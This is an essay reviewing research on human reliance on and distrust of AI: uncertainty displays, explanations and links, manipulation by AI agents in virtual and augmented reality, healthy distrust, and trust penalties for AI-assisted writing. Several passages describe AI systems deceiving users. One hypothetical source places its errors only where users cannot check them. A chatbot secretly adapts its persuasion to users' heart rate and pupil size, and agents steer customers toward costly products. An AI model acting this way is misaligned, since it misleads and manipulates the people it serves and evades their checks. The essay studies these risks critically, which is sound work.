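Users can't see the chance of error, so they judge it from the answer itself, including its tone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people take statements without hedges as confident assertions, which may lead them to overestimate how reliable an answer is. Training may partly explain why models leave out hedges, since *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer more certain responses when they rate models.

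One remedy is to display the model's uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this with 192 American graduates who did not have medical jobs. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also follow the model's links or search the web. A quarter were shown no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading behind the model's least certain words.

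The shading made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, compared with 67% without it), whether its answers were right or wrong. The diagram made people check less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is unclear, because the paper also gives click rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones in the diagram group, which can't average 32%. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

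Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that models' uncertainty estimates are often too low to be useful. The shading also shows only how predictable a word was, and a model may give "safer" and "better" similar probabilities without being uncertain about the drug. The study's design may have limited any benefit too, since the researchers balanced the questions by both the model's uncertainty and its correctness. If uncertainty was high about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, participants couldn't have learned much from it. Wording can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but" worked less well.

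*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on explanations and links. In this preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose replies came from ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation (supporting details) and whether it came with three links.

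| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With links | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already thought. This shows why Schemmer and colleagues ask participants for their own answer first. The rows can still be compared with each other. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether or not it was right, while links made them agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones.

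People clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, though that is far more often than surveys of people's habits suggest. The links were also better than many that people encounter in practice, since all of them led to real, relevant pages whose information tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that commercial chatbots can misrepresent or invent sources, and that in an earlier study the mere presence of sources made people more confident. A user who sees links but doesn't open them may therefore be worse off than one who sees no links.

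Which design is best depends on how often the model is right. When half of its answers were wrong, people did best with links alone and got 53% of the questions right. If people agreed with right and wrong answers at the same rates when using a model that was right 95% of the time, they would do best with both links and explanations, at about 77%. But they would get 95% if they copied every answer. Over-reliance is easy to see in a study with many wrong answers, but it can be hard to see how much accuracy people would lose by rejecting right ones.

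Explanations can help when they contain a visible mistake. Theta once claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people relied less on those answers. Looking for contradictions takes seconds and needs no other source, but the other nine explanations contained none. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people who saw explanations overrode wrong advice 38% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, so there was no sign that explanations helped them recognise it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five earlier studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance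 only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

Another approach is to make people think first by withholding the AI's recommendation until they have committed to an answer, a device known as a cognitive forcing function. According to *AI Watchdog*, in tasks with a single decision, such devices have reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such devices failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that forcing people to think first can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, as general distrust does.

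*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. The paper similarly concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior, and that making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

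These experiments can't show whether the gap between confidence and accuracy has narrowed in current models, because the two most detailed experiments used answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024. The AA-Omniscience results suggest some progress, since certain 2026 models decline to answer many more of the questions they would otherwise get wrong. But the wrong answers they still give may be worded as confidently as the correct ones, so it is unclear whether users can now judge a model's accuracy any better from its tone.

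### Errors where nobody can look

The checking rule treats the chance of an error and the chance of finding it as unrelated. A deceptive source can link them by being wrong only where the user can't check. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, and the user has no way to check 10% of all its answers. If all the errors fall in that 10%, then for every 1,000 answers, the 100 the user can't check include all 20 wrong ones. The error rate is 20% among those 100 answers and zero among the rest.

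Her own experience would mislead her. If she checked 200 of the answers she can check, she would find no errors, and a standard statistical estimate would put the error rate below about 1.5%. With £500 at stake, she would expect to lose at most £7.50 on average by relying on the chatbot. For the answers she can't check, the true figure is £100. The checking rule correctly implies that a check that can't find the error is a waste of money, but that doesn't mean she should rely on the answer. She can discard it or ask someone who can check it, such as a pharmacist.

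Errors can collect where users are unlikely to catch them, even when no one intends to deceive. Obscure subjects are hard for models to get right and for users to check. Training on people's ratings could have a similar effect, because raters penalise the mistakes they notice and may reward the ones they miss. If obscurity is the cause, though, the errors stay in the same subjects, and a user who learns this can avoid them. A strategic source could change where it misleads her once it could predict what she checks. Mirsky and colleagues therefore distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception, and they point to mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which telling the truth is a participant's best option. Such rules would reduce people's need to catch lies, but only if they rest on correct assumptions about what the participants want and know.

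Schemmer and colleagues assume that the adviser shares the user's goals, unlike a financial adviser who earns a bonus on certain products. They note that the designers of a system with such incentives often have no interest in helping people question its advice. The two ratios can also fail to detect manipulation. When the chatbot steered the woman to the expensive paracetamol, it gave her no wrong answer to resist, so her relative self-reliance could have been perfect. It is also unclear whether thinking first would have protected her, since *AI Watchdog* reports no test of cognitive forcing against manipulative design in longer conversations.

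Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that people can use to decide whether to trust a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A record of right answers is information about performance, and a deceptive source can build a good record by answering correctly wherever it expects to be checked. Information about purpose, such as who pays for the recommendations, is harder to get but doesn't depend on catching an error.

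Checks that the source can't predict also help, provided they include answers the user can't judge. If the woman picked five of those 100 answers at random and took them to a pharmacist who could recognise any error, she would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Checking 200 of the other 900 would turn up no errors.

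## What happens to critical judgement in virtual environments?

Suppose the woman puts on a headset and takes her question about ibuprofen to a virtual pharmacy. A language model in the form of a pharmacist in a white coat looks at her across the counter and answers aloud. The answer may be word for word what the chatbot would have written, but she will find it harder to check because the leaflet on the counter, the certificate on the wall and the customer who nods in agreement all come from the same program. She has to leave the virtual pharmacy to reach an independent source, such as the drug regulator's page.

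Virtual reality (VR) replaces what people see and hear with a computer-generated scene, usually through a headset. Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual things to their view of the real world. An avatar is a virtual body that a person or a program can control.

### Two illusions that survive knowing better

The VR researcher Mel Slater divides presence into two illusions. The place illusion is the sense of being in the place the headset shows. Plausibility is the sense that the events there are really happening. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* quotes his remark that people have the place illusion "in spite of the sure knowledge that you are not there".

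The place illusion comes largely from movement. *Is Consciousness First in Virtual Reality?* (Slater and Sanchez-Vives, 2022) explains that people explore real surroundings with their bodies, leaning in to see detail or crouching to look under a table. If the display responds to these movements as real surroundings would, the brain's simplest hypothesis is that they are there. They remember putting on the headset and can feel its weight, but this knowledge hardly affects what they perceive, and they step back from a virtual precipice. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) similarly argues that AR needs consistency more than sharp pictures. A dark room seems as real as a bright one until someone's leg passes through a table.

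Plausibility depends more on what people expect. Doctors in a virtual consultation were disturbed because they couldn't read the computer on their desk. Yet patients in a therapy for fear of heights saw a whale swim between the buildings and found it strange, but it didn't spoil the illusion.

These responses only partly resemble what Coleridge called the willing suspension of disbelief, in which readers set aside their objections for the sake of a story. The comparison fits the whale fairly well, since the patients accepted it much as readers accept a talking wolf. But someone who steps back from the precipice does so while knowing there is no drop, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after she has measured them. A reader also has to cooperate to keep a story going, while a VR user gets the place illusion just by turning her head.

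A critical attitude can therefore coexist with both illusions, because it concerns whether the information is correct. The woman can feel that she is in a pharmacy and still ask how the pharmacist knows about lisinopril, as she might in a real one. Knowing that she is wearing a headset doesn't tell her whether the answer is right. The white coat and the certificate would be good evidence in a real pharmacy, where they are connected to examinations and a licensing body, but a designer can add them to a virtual pharmacy without the pharmacist having any qualifications.

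*Presence Is Reality* argues that there is no evidence that people bring different perceptual expectations to VR than to the physical world. If their social expectations also carry over, a user may take a virtual pharmacist's white coat as a sign of expertise without deciding to, as she might in a real pharmacy. This is a guess, since expecting a table to be solid is not much like expecting a pharmacist to be qualified.

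If a glitch makes the pharmacist's hand sink into the counter, the woman may start to doubt the advice again. Slater and Sanchez-Vives call the moments when the illusion fails breaks in presence. But the quality of the animation is poor evidence for or against the advice, because a program can animate hands badly and still be right about drugs. *Self++* (2026), a design proposal for AI in immersive systems, claims that immersive guidance can inflate people's sense of their own competence and that a single failure can make their trust collapse.

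### Does a virtual world deceive the people in it?

The philosopher David Chalmers denies that every virtual world deceives its visitors, although calling presence an illusion suggests that it does. He holds that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, which can affect each other and the people who use them. A virtual flower is a digital object rather than a plant, and an experienced user who sees it as a virtual flower makes no mistake. Some virtual things, such as calculators, are also full members of their kind because they do the same job, but a virtual car is not, since it can't physically transport anyone.

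Fictionalists such as Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman treat virtual objects as part of a make-believe. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, only the stumps are real. In the same way, the computer and its display are real props, and a virtual flower exists only in the fiction they support. Slater and Sanchez-Vives take a position between fictionalism and Chalmers's view that virtual objects are real. They think the perception of a virtual flower is as real as any other, but that the flower is not real from the standpoint of someone outside the virtual environment. They also point out that the system doesn't draw an object while nobody is looking at it, so only a database entry remains. For Chalmers, that entry would be a good candidate for the object itself.

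Neither view excuses a pharmacist who says that ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, because the statement is about real tablets. But under fictionalism, the company could argue that the whole pharmacy was a game and that the pharmacist's statement, like a line in a play, wasn't an assertion. That defence is weak if the company invited people to bring real medical questions. It is hardly available on Chalmers's view, according to which the woman had a real conversation in digital surroundings.

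For Chalmers, the certificate on the wall is a real digital object but not a real qualification, and it misleads her if she takes it for one. For a fictionalist, it is a prop in a fiction and misleads only someone who doesn't know the scene is fictional. In practice, both would want her to know which parts of the scene also hold outside it.

In AR, people may not know that some of what they see is virtual. Rosenberg imagines a sports fan who sees a passer-by in his team's jersey, which advertises a bar a few blocks ahead. The passer-by is virtual, and other people in the street don't see him. The fan can't perceive him as a virtual person, or join in a make-believe about him, unless he knows that the passer-by is virtual. So the realist and the fictionalist can agree that the advertiser has deceived the fan.

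### What a body adds to a language model

An agent with a face could gain trust by resembling its user. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban agents from blending some of a user's features into their own, an effect he compares to family resemblance. The best-known evidence comes from Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues, who blended voters' faces into photographs of unfamiliar candidates. Voters preferred the candidates who resembled them, without noticing why. When the candidates were Bush and Kerry, the resemblance did not sway strong partisans. These studies used still photographs, so it is unclear how much resemblance would increase trust in a talking agent that gives advice about drugs.

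An agent could also take on the appearance of someone its user already trusts. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* (Oliva, Wiesing and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration of this at a VR conference in 2025. The audience watched a panel discussion on a large screen among avatars that looked like the panellists. After 15 minutes, Slater and another panellist secretly swapped avatars and imitated each other, while the moderator kept using the names that matched the avatars. Of the 100 people who answered a questionnaire, between 38 and 45 had missed the swap, depending on the question, although many of them knew both men.

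The viewers did not wear headsets, and Oliva and colleagues say that immersion could help or hurt. People inside the scene would be closer to the speakers' gestures, but they might also treat the scene as real, and in real life people don't swap bodies. Clumsy animation may also have hidden the differences.

Gaze is useful because it connects what an agent says to nearby objects. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), animal-like agents appeared in the user's physical surroundings. When such an agent looks back and forth between an object and where it should go, people can understand this as a request. The paper suggests that this connection to the surroundings made the agents more persuasive. A pharmacist could steer a customer by glancing at the expensive paracetamol, without saying anything the customer might later dispute.

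The evidence on mimicry is mixed. In 2005 Bailenson and Nick Yee had a virtual agent argue for a policy while copying each listener's head movements after a four-second delay. This agent was more persuasive than one that replayed another person's movements, and listeners generally failed to notice the copying. In 2016 Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton found that mimicry increased rapport in one VR study but had no effect on rapport or trust in a second, preregistered one. None of these agents used a language model, so the experiments isolate the effect of the movements but don't show what mimicry adds to a fluent, responsive conversation.

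### Rosenberg's loop

Rosenberg's main worry is a system that watches how a person reacts and changes its approach accordingly. He calls it the AI Manipulation Problem and describes four steps:

1. The system tries to influence a particular person.
2. It detects how the person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to the reaction.
4. It repeats these steps to get as close as possible to its goal.

He compares this to a thermostat, which measures a house's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. In his example, a man in AR glasses sits in a coffeehouse, and a virtual couple appears at the next table while he is looking elsewhere. They chat until the man's gaze or pupils show that he is listening, then start talking about how much they like their new car. If he shows interest in the engine but not in the sound system, they talk about the engine. The man thinks he is overhearing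 two customers and does not know that they are responding to his face.

Rosenberg argues from what existing components could do together and reports no experiment on the whole loop. The comparison with a thermostat also makes the task look easier than it is, because a thermostat directly measures the temperature it controls. The man's faster pulse may come from interest, annoyance or caffeine, none of which is the same as wanting the car.

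The first step has the most evidence, though much of it comes from text-based studies, such as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the next two. Twenty-four people wearing VR headsets each had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes, with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that had no body and argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model also received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. It was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

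Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Across all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's side 25 times out of 47 with the signals and 12 times out of 46 without them. Wei and colleagues excluded three conversations that started from a neutral opinion. The difference is large, but the sample is small, and a bigger experiment might well find a smaller difference.

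It is also unclear how much the signals contributed, because Wei and colleagues removed both the signals and the instructions to read the person's state and adapt to it. The model may have argued better because it was told to choose a tone, regardless of the person's pulse. With the signals on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them, so it asserted more. Giving the model another person's heart rate with the same instructions could separate the two explanations.

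The fourth step remains largely untested. The chatbot received new readings at every turn, but the study doesn't show that it got better at persuading a particular person over time. Rosenberg expects platforms to record which tactics work on whom, over months and across many different characters. A study of a few minutes' conversation with a new user can't confirm or refute that. Wei and colleagues also cite large studies in which tailoring messages to people added little to a strong general argument. If that is also true for people wearing headsets, the loop may matter less than the quality of the arguments.

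### Trust, disclosure and memory

Giving an AI agent a virtual body doesn't reliably make people trust it more. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust in language-model agents at 7.5 out of 10 when they heard only a voice and 7.05 when the agent appeared as a virtual human, though this difference is small relative to the spread of the ratings.

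*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the largest experiment on persuasion, assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of four speaking avatars (a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson or an unnamed woman), to type to a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars and the chatbot all had the same facts. Each avatar led people to pick more sustainable products than the chatbot did, and the chatbot seems to have made almost no difference.

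The participants used ordinary screens and bought nothing. The avatars spoke, whereas the chatbot typed, so the voice may explain the difference between them. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive study in which a body increased presence but did not reliably change which snacks people chose.

*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) comes closest to the virtual pharmacy. Twenty-one people browsed an app store in VR with an avatar that ran on a language model, with a text chatbot, or alone. Both kinds of help made them consider privacy more deliberately, and they mostly used what they learned to rule apps out. The avatar increased interest and social presence for some of them, while the text was better for careful review at their own pace. Listeners have to follow the speaker's pace and can't look back at an earlier sentence to check whether a later one contradicts it.

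Beliefs about who controls an avatar can matter as much as the avatar itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, cite an earlier study in which people were more willing to disclose information to a virtual interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it. In their own study, 24 people in VR asked virtual humans five fixed questions after hearing whether a person or a program was in control. In half of the interviews, control secretly switched between person and program after the second answer. The researchers found no evidence that participants updated their belief after the switch. There was little to notice, though, because the "program" played recordings of the same experimenter who answered live.

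Few of these experiments combine everything that worries Rosenberg:

| Experiment | People | Headset | Visible body | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | yes | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 | yes | yes | no |
| Oliva and colleagues | 100 | no | yes | for one panellist |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn | 576 | no | yes | yes |
| *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* | 21 | yes | yes | yes |

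The only one with all three features tested an assistant that was meant to help people, not to manipulate them.

The evidence that immersion distorts memory is older and more scattered. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (2023) cites an experiment by Segovia and a colleague in which some children later remembered a virtual experience as having really happened, though imagining an event can have a similar effect. The paper also repeats a warning by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and others that someone could combine deepfakes with the durable memories VR creates.

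Researchers dispute how durable those memories are. In *The reality of virtual reality*, people who took a ride in VR rated it as positively three days later as people who took the real ride, while those who saw it on a computer screen rated it less positively. But all of them had expected the real ride, so disappointment may have affected the ratings. *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding* notes that studies do not reliably replicate VR's memory advantage over screens.

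Work on generative AI and false memories has mostly used flat media. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video, answered questions about it, and had their memory tested again a week later. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) deals with AI-edited pictures and videos. Both papers give reason to run the same tests in a headset, but neither can show that a headset makes the problem worse.

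### Training people to expect misdirection

Aliman and Kester, in *AI-Related Misdirection Awareness In AIVR*, treat such risks as a matter of epistemic security, the protection of how a society creates knowledge and reasons about it. They argue that this security depends on people's epistemic agency, the sense that they can take an active part in the process. People who feel helpless against deepfakes may give up on telling true from false. Aliman and Kester also worry about self-sabotage, in which people fool themselves about what AI can do, even when no one is deceiving them.

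Aliman and Kester's remedy draws on research into stage magic. A magician can misdirect spectators' perception, memory or reasoning, for instance by hiding a movement behind a joke or retelling a trick slightly wrongly. They propose a VR game in which generative AI uses such methods on the player. On one level, the player tries to tell a person from an artificial agent and may well find it impossible. On the other, the player must work out which of two rooms contains a human scientist, who can stand out by coming up with something truly new on the spot.

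The game is a proposal, with no reported tests on players. It also relies on the contested assumption that AI can't imitate creative scientific work. Teaching this is risky because if players learned to treat originality as proof that they were dealing with a human, a more capable agent could exploit that belief. The game might also teach general suspicion, as the misinformation games that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed appear to have done.

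### Codes, marks and limits

Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger published a code of conduct for VR in 2016, when consumer headsets were new. Its central principle, which *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* quotes, is that nobody should run a VR experiment that will foreseeably cause a subject serious or lasting harm. They also wanted consent forms to warn that immersion can have lasting effects on behaviour and may carry unknown risks. The principle applies well to virtual versions of Milgram's experiments, in which participants believe they should give electric shocks to a computer-generated character. It is a poor guide for a shop that steers thousands of customers to a more expensive painkiller, because the harm to each is small and nobody is running an experiment.

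Newer codes also address developers. *From principles to practice* (Bernabe, Baraas and colleagues, 2026) describes one with seven articles of specific obligations and an ethical impact assessment. The researchers developed it through workshops and public consultation. These methods can show that people find a code reasonable, but not that it prevents manipulation.

Rosenberg wants artificial agents to look distinct from human representatives and to disclose when they are promoting something and who is paying. The findings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people tend to keep believing what they are told at the start. This helps if the label stays accurate, but a customer who is first told that a representative is human may go on believing it after a program takes over, so the label would have to change whenever control does. Labels can also make people less cautious, if they confide more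 in what they believe is a computer. In text, Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not reduce persuasion.

Marks don't protect against an impostor who leaves them off, so Oliva and colleagues propose ways to verify the person behind an avatar, but they have not tested any. The Immersive Futures Guild's *Truth & Epistemic Trust* (2026), a summary of an expert workshop, leaves open whether technology can enforce standards for the origin of virtual content or whether institutions have to.

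Rosenberg would ban real-time feedback loops that use tracking to optimise persuasion. He accepts that AR glasses must track people's location and behaviour to work, but says companies don't need to keep the data. Oliva and colleagues add that head and hand movements alone can identify a person, so the records may not be anonymous even with names removed.

Wei and colleagues ask for a mode without sensing that removes both the signals and the instructions to use them, and for logs that outsiders could inspect. Their comparison partly tested such a mode, and the chatbot persuaded less with both removed. Telling people about the sensing looks less promising, because opinions moved about as much after the announcement as before. Ratings of persuasiveness did fall, but the announcement always came at the midpoint, so tiredness or practice could explain the drop. One participant knew that the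 chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

A system could also deliberately interrupt the illusion, for example by fading out the pharmacy and showing the advice as plain text with a link before the customer pays. None of these experiments tested whether such a break improves judgement. The study of privacy assistants gives some reason to think the text would help, regardless of the break's effect. In VR, the woman can always break the illusion herself by taking off the headset and reading the leaflet in the box. With AR glasses, she would have to remember to take them off, or she might read the leaflet through the same display that showed her the pharmacist.

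## When is distrust justified, and who should exercise it?

People can take off a headset or close a chatbot, but they can't switch off an AI system that someone else uses to make decisions about them. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a woman whose health insurer buys a program that estimates her risk of a wide range of illnesses, and then raises her premium because of her score. They argue that she may be right to distrust the program even though independent agencies have certified it.

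### The insurer's score

The European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI list seven requirements, including robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness and human oversight. Paaßen and colleagues think such lists encourage the assumption that people will trust a system once it meets every requirement. Psychologists can test that assumption, but whether people should trust a system also depends on who uses it and on whom, which the lists barely cover.

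The customer has at least three grounds for distrust. The insurer earns more if its program overestimates her risk, she can't see how the program reaches its score, and perhaps nobody should leave such a serious decision to a machine. The first ground holds even if the insurer has never overcharged anyone.

Suppose the program misjudges 100 of the insurer's 1,000 customers, scoring 50 too high and 50 too low. The insurer investigates customers whose claims cost more than expected and corrects their scores, but has no reason to investigate healthy people who pay too much. After a year, a test would show that the program's error rate had halved, but the 50 customers it still misjudges are all overpaying.

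The healthy distrust that Paaßen and colleagues recommend is partly reasoned and partly felt, and may begin as a sense that something isn't right. This distrust concerns a particular use of AI in its social setting, so the same program could deserve trust if the woman's doctor used it to decide which check-ups to offer her. The insurer's program makes predictions rather than generating text, but the argument also applies to a chatbot that tells customers what their policy includes. Its answers could all be true and still omit the clause that would let a customer claim.

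Paaßen and colleagues also apply Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. The insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the score, but the score is a danger to the customer because she didn't make that decision. On Luhmann's terms, it makes no sense to ask her to trust the score. She can only criticise the insurance system around it, unless she can move to an insurer that doesn't score its customers.

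### Distrust of the answer and distrust of the arrangement

Peters and Visser also recommend a healthy amount of distrust, but only of wrong outputs. They want a user to remain willing to use the system but hold back if, and only if, relying on the output would be a mistake. Researchers can easily miss this attitude. The most common questionnaire about trust in automation has 12 statements, five of them about distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest. Someone who trusts a system a good deal and watches it closely then gets much the same score as someone with no strong view.

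A third proposal, from education, is critical trust. In *Critical Trust in Generative AI*, Mattison, Wilkins and Conrad want university students to combine confidence that chatbots are useful with disciplined scepticism about what they produce. A student postpones judgement on a doubtful output and takes it to a "critical friend group", whose members ask each other uncomfortable questions. If she suspects a reference is invented, she brings her evidence and the group works through it in timed steps. The group also discusses whether she should have used AI for that assignment at all.

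Mattison and colleagues have not tested the method, though they hope a future scale could be used to find the best level of critical trust. They compare chatbot users to gamers, who let a game feel real while knowing it isn't, and they want students to talk to a chatbot in the same state of mind. This part of the method looks doubtful, because Natale thinks users of such technology overestimate their control over that state of mind.

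For Peters and Visser, a customer who distrusts the insurer's score when it is correct has made an error. For Paaßen and colleagues, she may be fully justified, because she objects to an insurer scoring her for profit, whatever the number. Mattison and colleagues are closer to Paaßen and colleagues on the reasons for distrust. They cite the Tuskegee study, in which the US government told Black men that they were receiving treatment while researchers observed their untreated syphilis, and they think such a history should make people wary. But they leave less room for refusing to use AI than Paaßen and colleagues do, because they conclude that students should keep using chatbots and check the results together, partly because employers will expect the skill.

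A customer can need both kinds of distrust, one to decide whether to believe a number and the other to decide whether to accept the arrangement that produced it. Experiments on whether distrust helps people catch errors can provide evidence for or against the first kind, but they can't refute the second. The second kind therefore needs some other check, or it could be used to excuse any prejudice against machines.

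### What a distrustful person trusts

Paaßen and colleagues draw on Wittgenstein, who held that people can doubt any particular thing but not everything at once. Since distrusting one thing always requires trusting another, as Luhmann also thought, they judge distrust by what the distrustful person trusts instead. A doctor who rejects an AI diagnosis trusts her experience with the disease. A computer scientist with no medical training may notice an artefact in the scan and trust what he knows about how models fail. A customer who distrusts AI scoring after reading reports of bias trusts the reporters.

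By this test, a man's distrust is unhealthy if he ignores a chatbot's correct warning about ibuprofen because an influencer told him that all drug information is propaganda. He has replaced a fairly good source with a bad one. The test still requires people to judge whether the second source is reliable, but they often know more about that source, or can find out.

Healthy distrust is harder to reach than its definition suggests, because many people have only a vague unease to go on, which may be a reason to look further but is seldom enough to justify rejecting anything. Paaßen and colleagues accept this. The people a system fails are often the first to notice, as when face recognition works worse on darker skin, while those it serves well never find out what they were trusting. But noticing a problem doesn't give people the power to act on it. Workplace rules may require an employee to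 follow a program's result, and someone applying for welfare may also have to accept one. Paaßen and colleagues therefore call healthy distrust a limited option, and think that regulation or institutions often have to do what individuals can't.

The friend groups are a partial answer for students. Mattison and colleagues think the groups would help most for students with no college-educated parent to advise them, since other members could spot an invented reference before it hurts a student's grade or reputation. But a group of beginners may share the same gaps in knowledge, and someone has to become suspicious first. Students who work evenings also have less time for meetings.

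Another objection is that distrust is unfair to good systems and wastes what they offer. Paaßen and colleagues raise it themselves, asking how long an institution should wait for everyone to get over their distrust. They reply that past discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify the delay, which gives people time to learn about a proposed use and decide whether they want it. This reply is convincing for the insurer, whose customers lose little if it waits six months, but less so for a hospital program that catches dangerous drug combinations, because some patients may be harmed during the wait.

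Distrust is unfair only if it wrongs someone. If a chatbot has no interests, a user who underrates it wrongs nobody and mostly harms herself. But when a person has written something with a chatbot's help, underrating the text can wrong that person.

### When suspicion spreads to people

In AI-mediated communication, a program alters, improves or writes the messages that people send each other. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that this endangers epistemic trust on social media. People tend to trust such messages less, and this distrust is only sometimes justified. When it isn't, they argue, the writer suffers an epistemic injustice, because others wrong her by giving her word less credit than it deserves.

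A reader might come across two accounts that post advice about blood pressure. One publishes generated text without anyone reading it first. The other belongs to a nurse who writes in her second language and has a chatbot correct her grammar. A reader who can't tell them apart faces the dilemma that Sahebi and Formosa describe. Trusting both as much as before risks being gullible about the first account, while trusting both less risks being unjust to the nurse.

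Readers sometimes don't need to know who wrote a piece of advice, because they can check the advice itself. But when a nurse describes what she saw on her ward last night, they have only her word for it.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins measured the size of the loss of trust in a preregistered experiment, published in April 2026 as *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. Each of 547 people read either a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, supposedly from someone called JT. They were then told how JT had written it, and rated how trustworthy JT seemed from 1 to 7.

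| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT, with help from AI | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

Everyone who saw the email read the same words, as did everyone who saw the post, so the differences within each column come from what people believed about the author. For the email, the small gap between JT alone and JT with help could be chance. People were also less willing to use the text to form their own opinion when they believed AI had written all of it. The lowest ratings are close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the average reader had stopped trusting JT without actively distrusting JT.

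Some of this penalty seems fair. The scale included honesty and sincerity, and people in the last group had read that JT neither helped write the text nor oversaw it. The drop for the post with AI help is harder to defend, since JT had used AI only to refine and present JT's own thoughts. Sahebi and Formosa would call this kind of loss unjustified.

The participants also thought it important for writers to disclose the use of AI (5.40 out of 7). Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people demand disclosure and then punish it, which gives writers a reason not to disclose. But when asked how disclosure would affect their view of a text, participants gave an average answer of 4.17, slightly on the favourable side of neutral. They may not have known how they would react, or may have had lighter uses of AI in mind.

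The experiment also doesn't establish that writers are better off not disclosing AI use. Everyone in the comparison group read that JT had used no AI, whereas a real writer who doesn't disclose usually says nothing either way, and readers may suspect AI anyway. Sahebi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jakesch and others in which people saw a mixture of Airbnb profiles and placed less trust in the ones they suspected were AI-generated. If suspicion alone reduces trust, a host who writes stiffly can lose trust without having used AI. First impressions may also overstate how much disclosure reduces trust. In a study of remote collaboration that Sahebi and colleagues mention, AI-mediated communication reduced trust at first, but working relationships grew stronger when people were suitably open about it.

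### The liar's dividend

Doubt about what is real can also help liars. A minister shown taking a bribe in a genuine recording can claim that it is a deepfake. The minister doesn't need to prove this, because raising enough doubt is sufficient. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. It grows as the public learns about fakes, including from people who warn about them in good faith. An innocent minister would deny a fake just as firmly, so viewers can learn very little from the denial alone.

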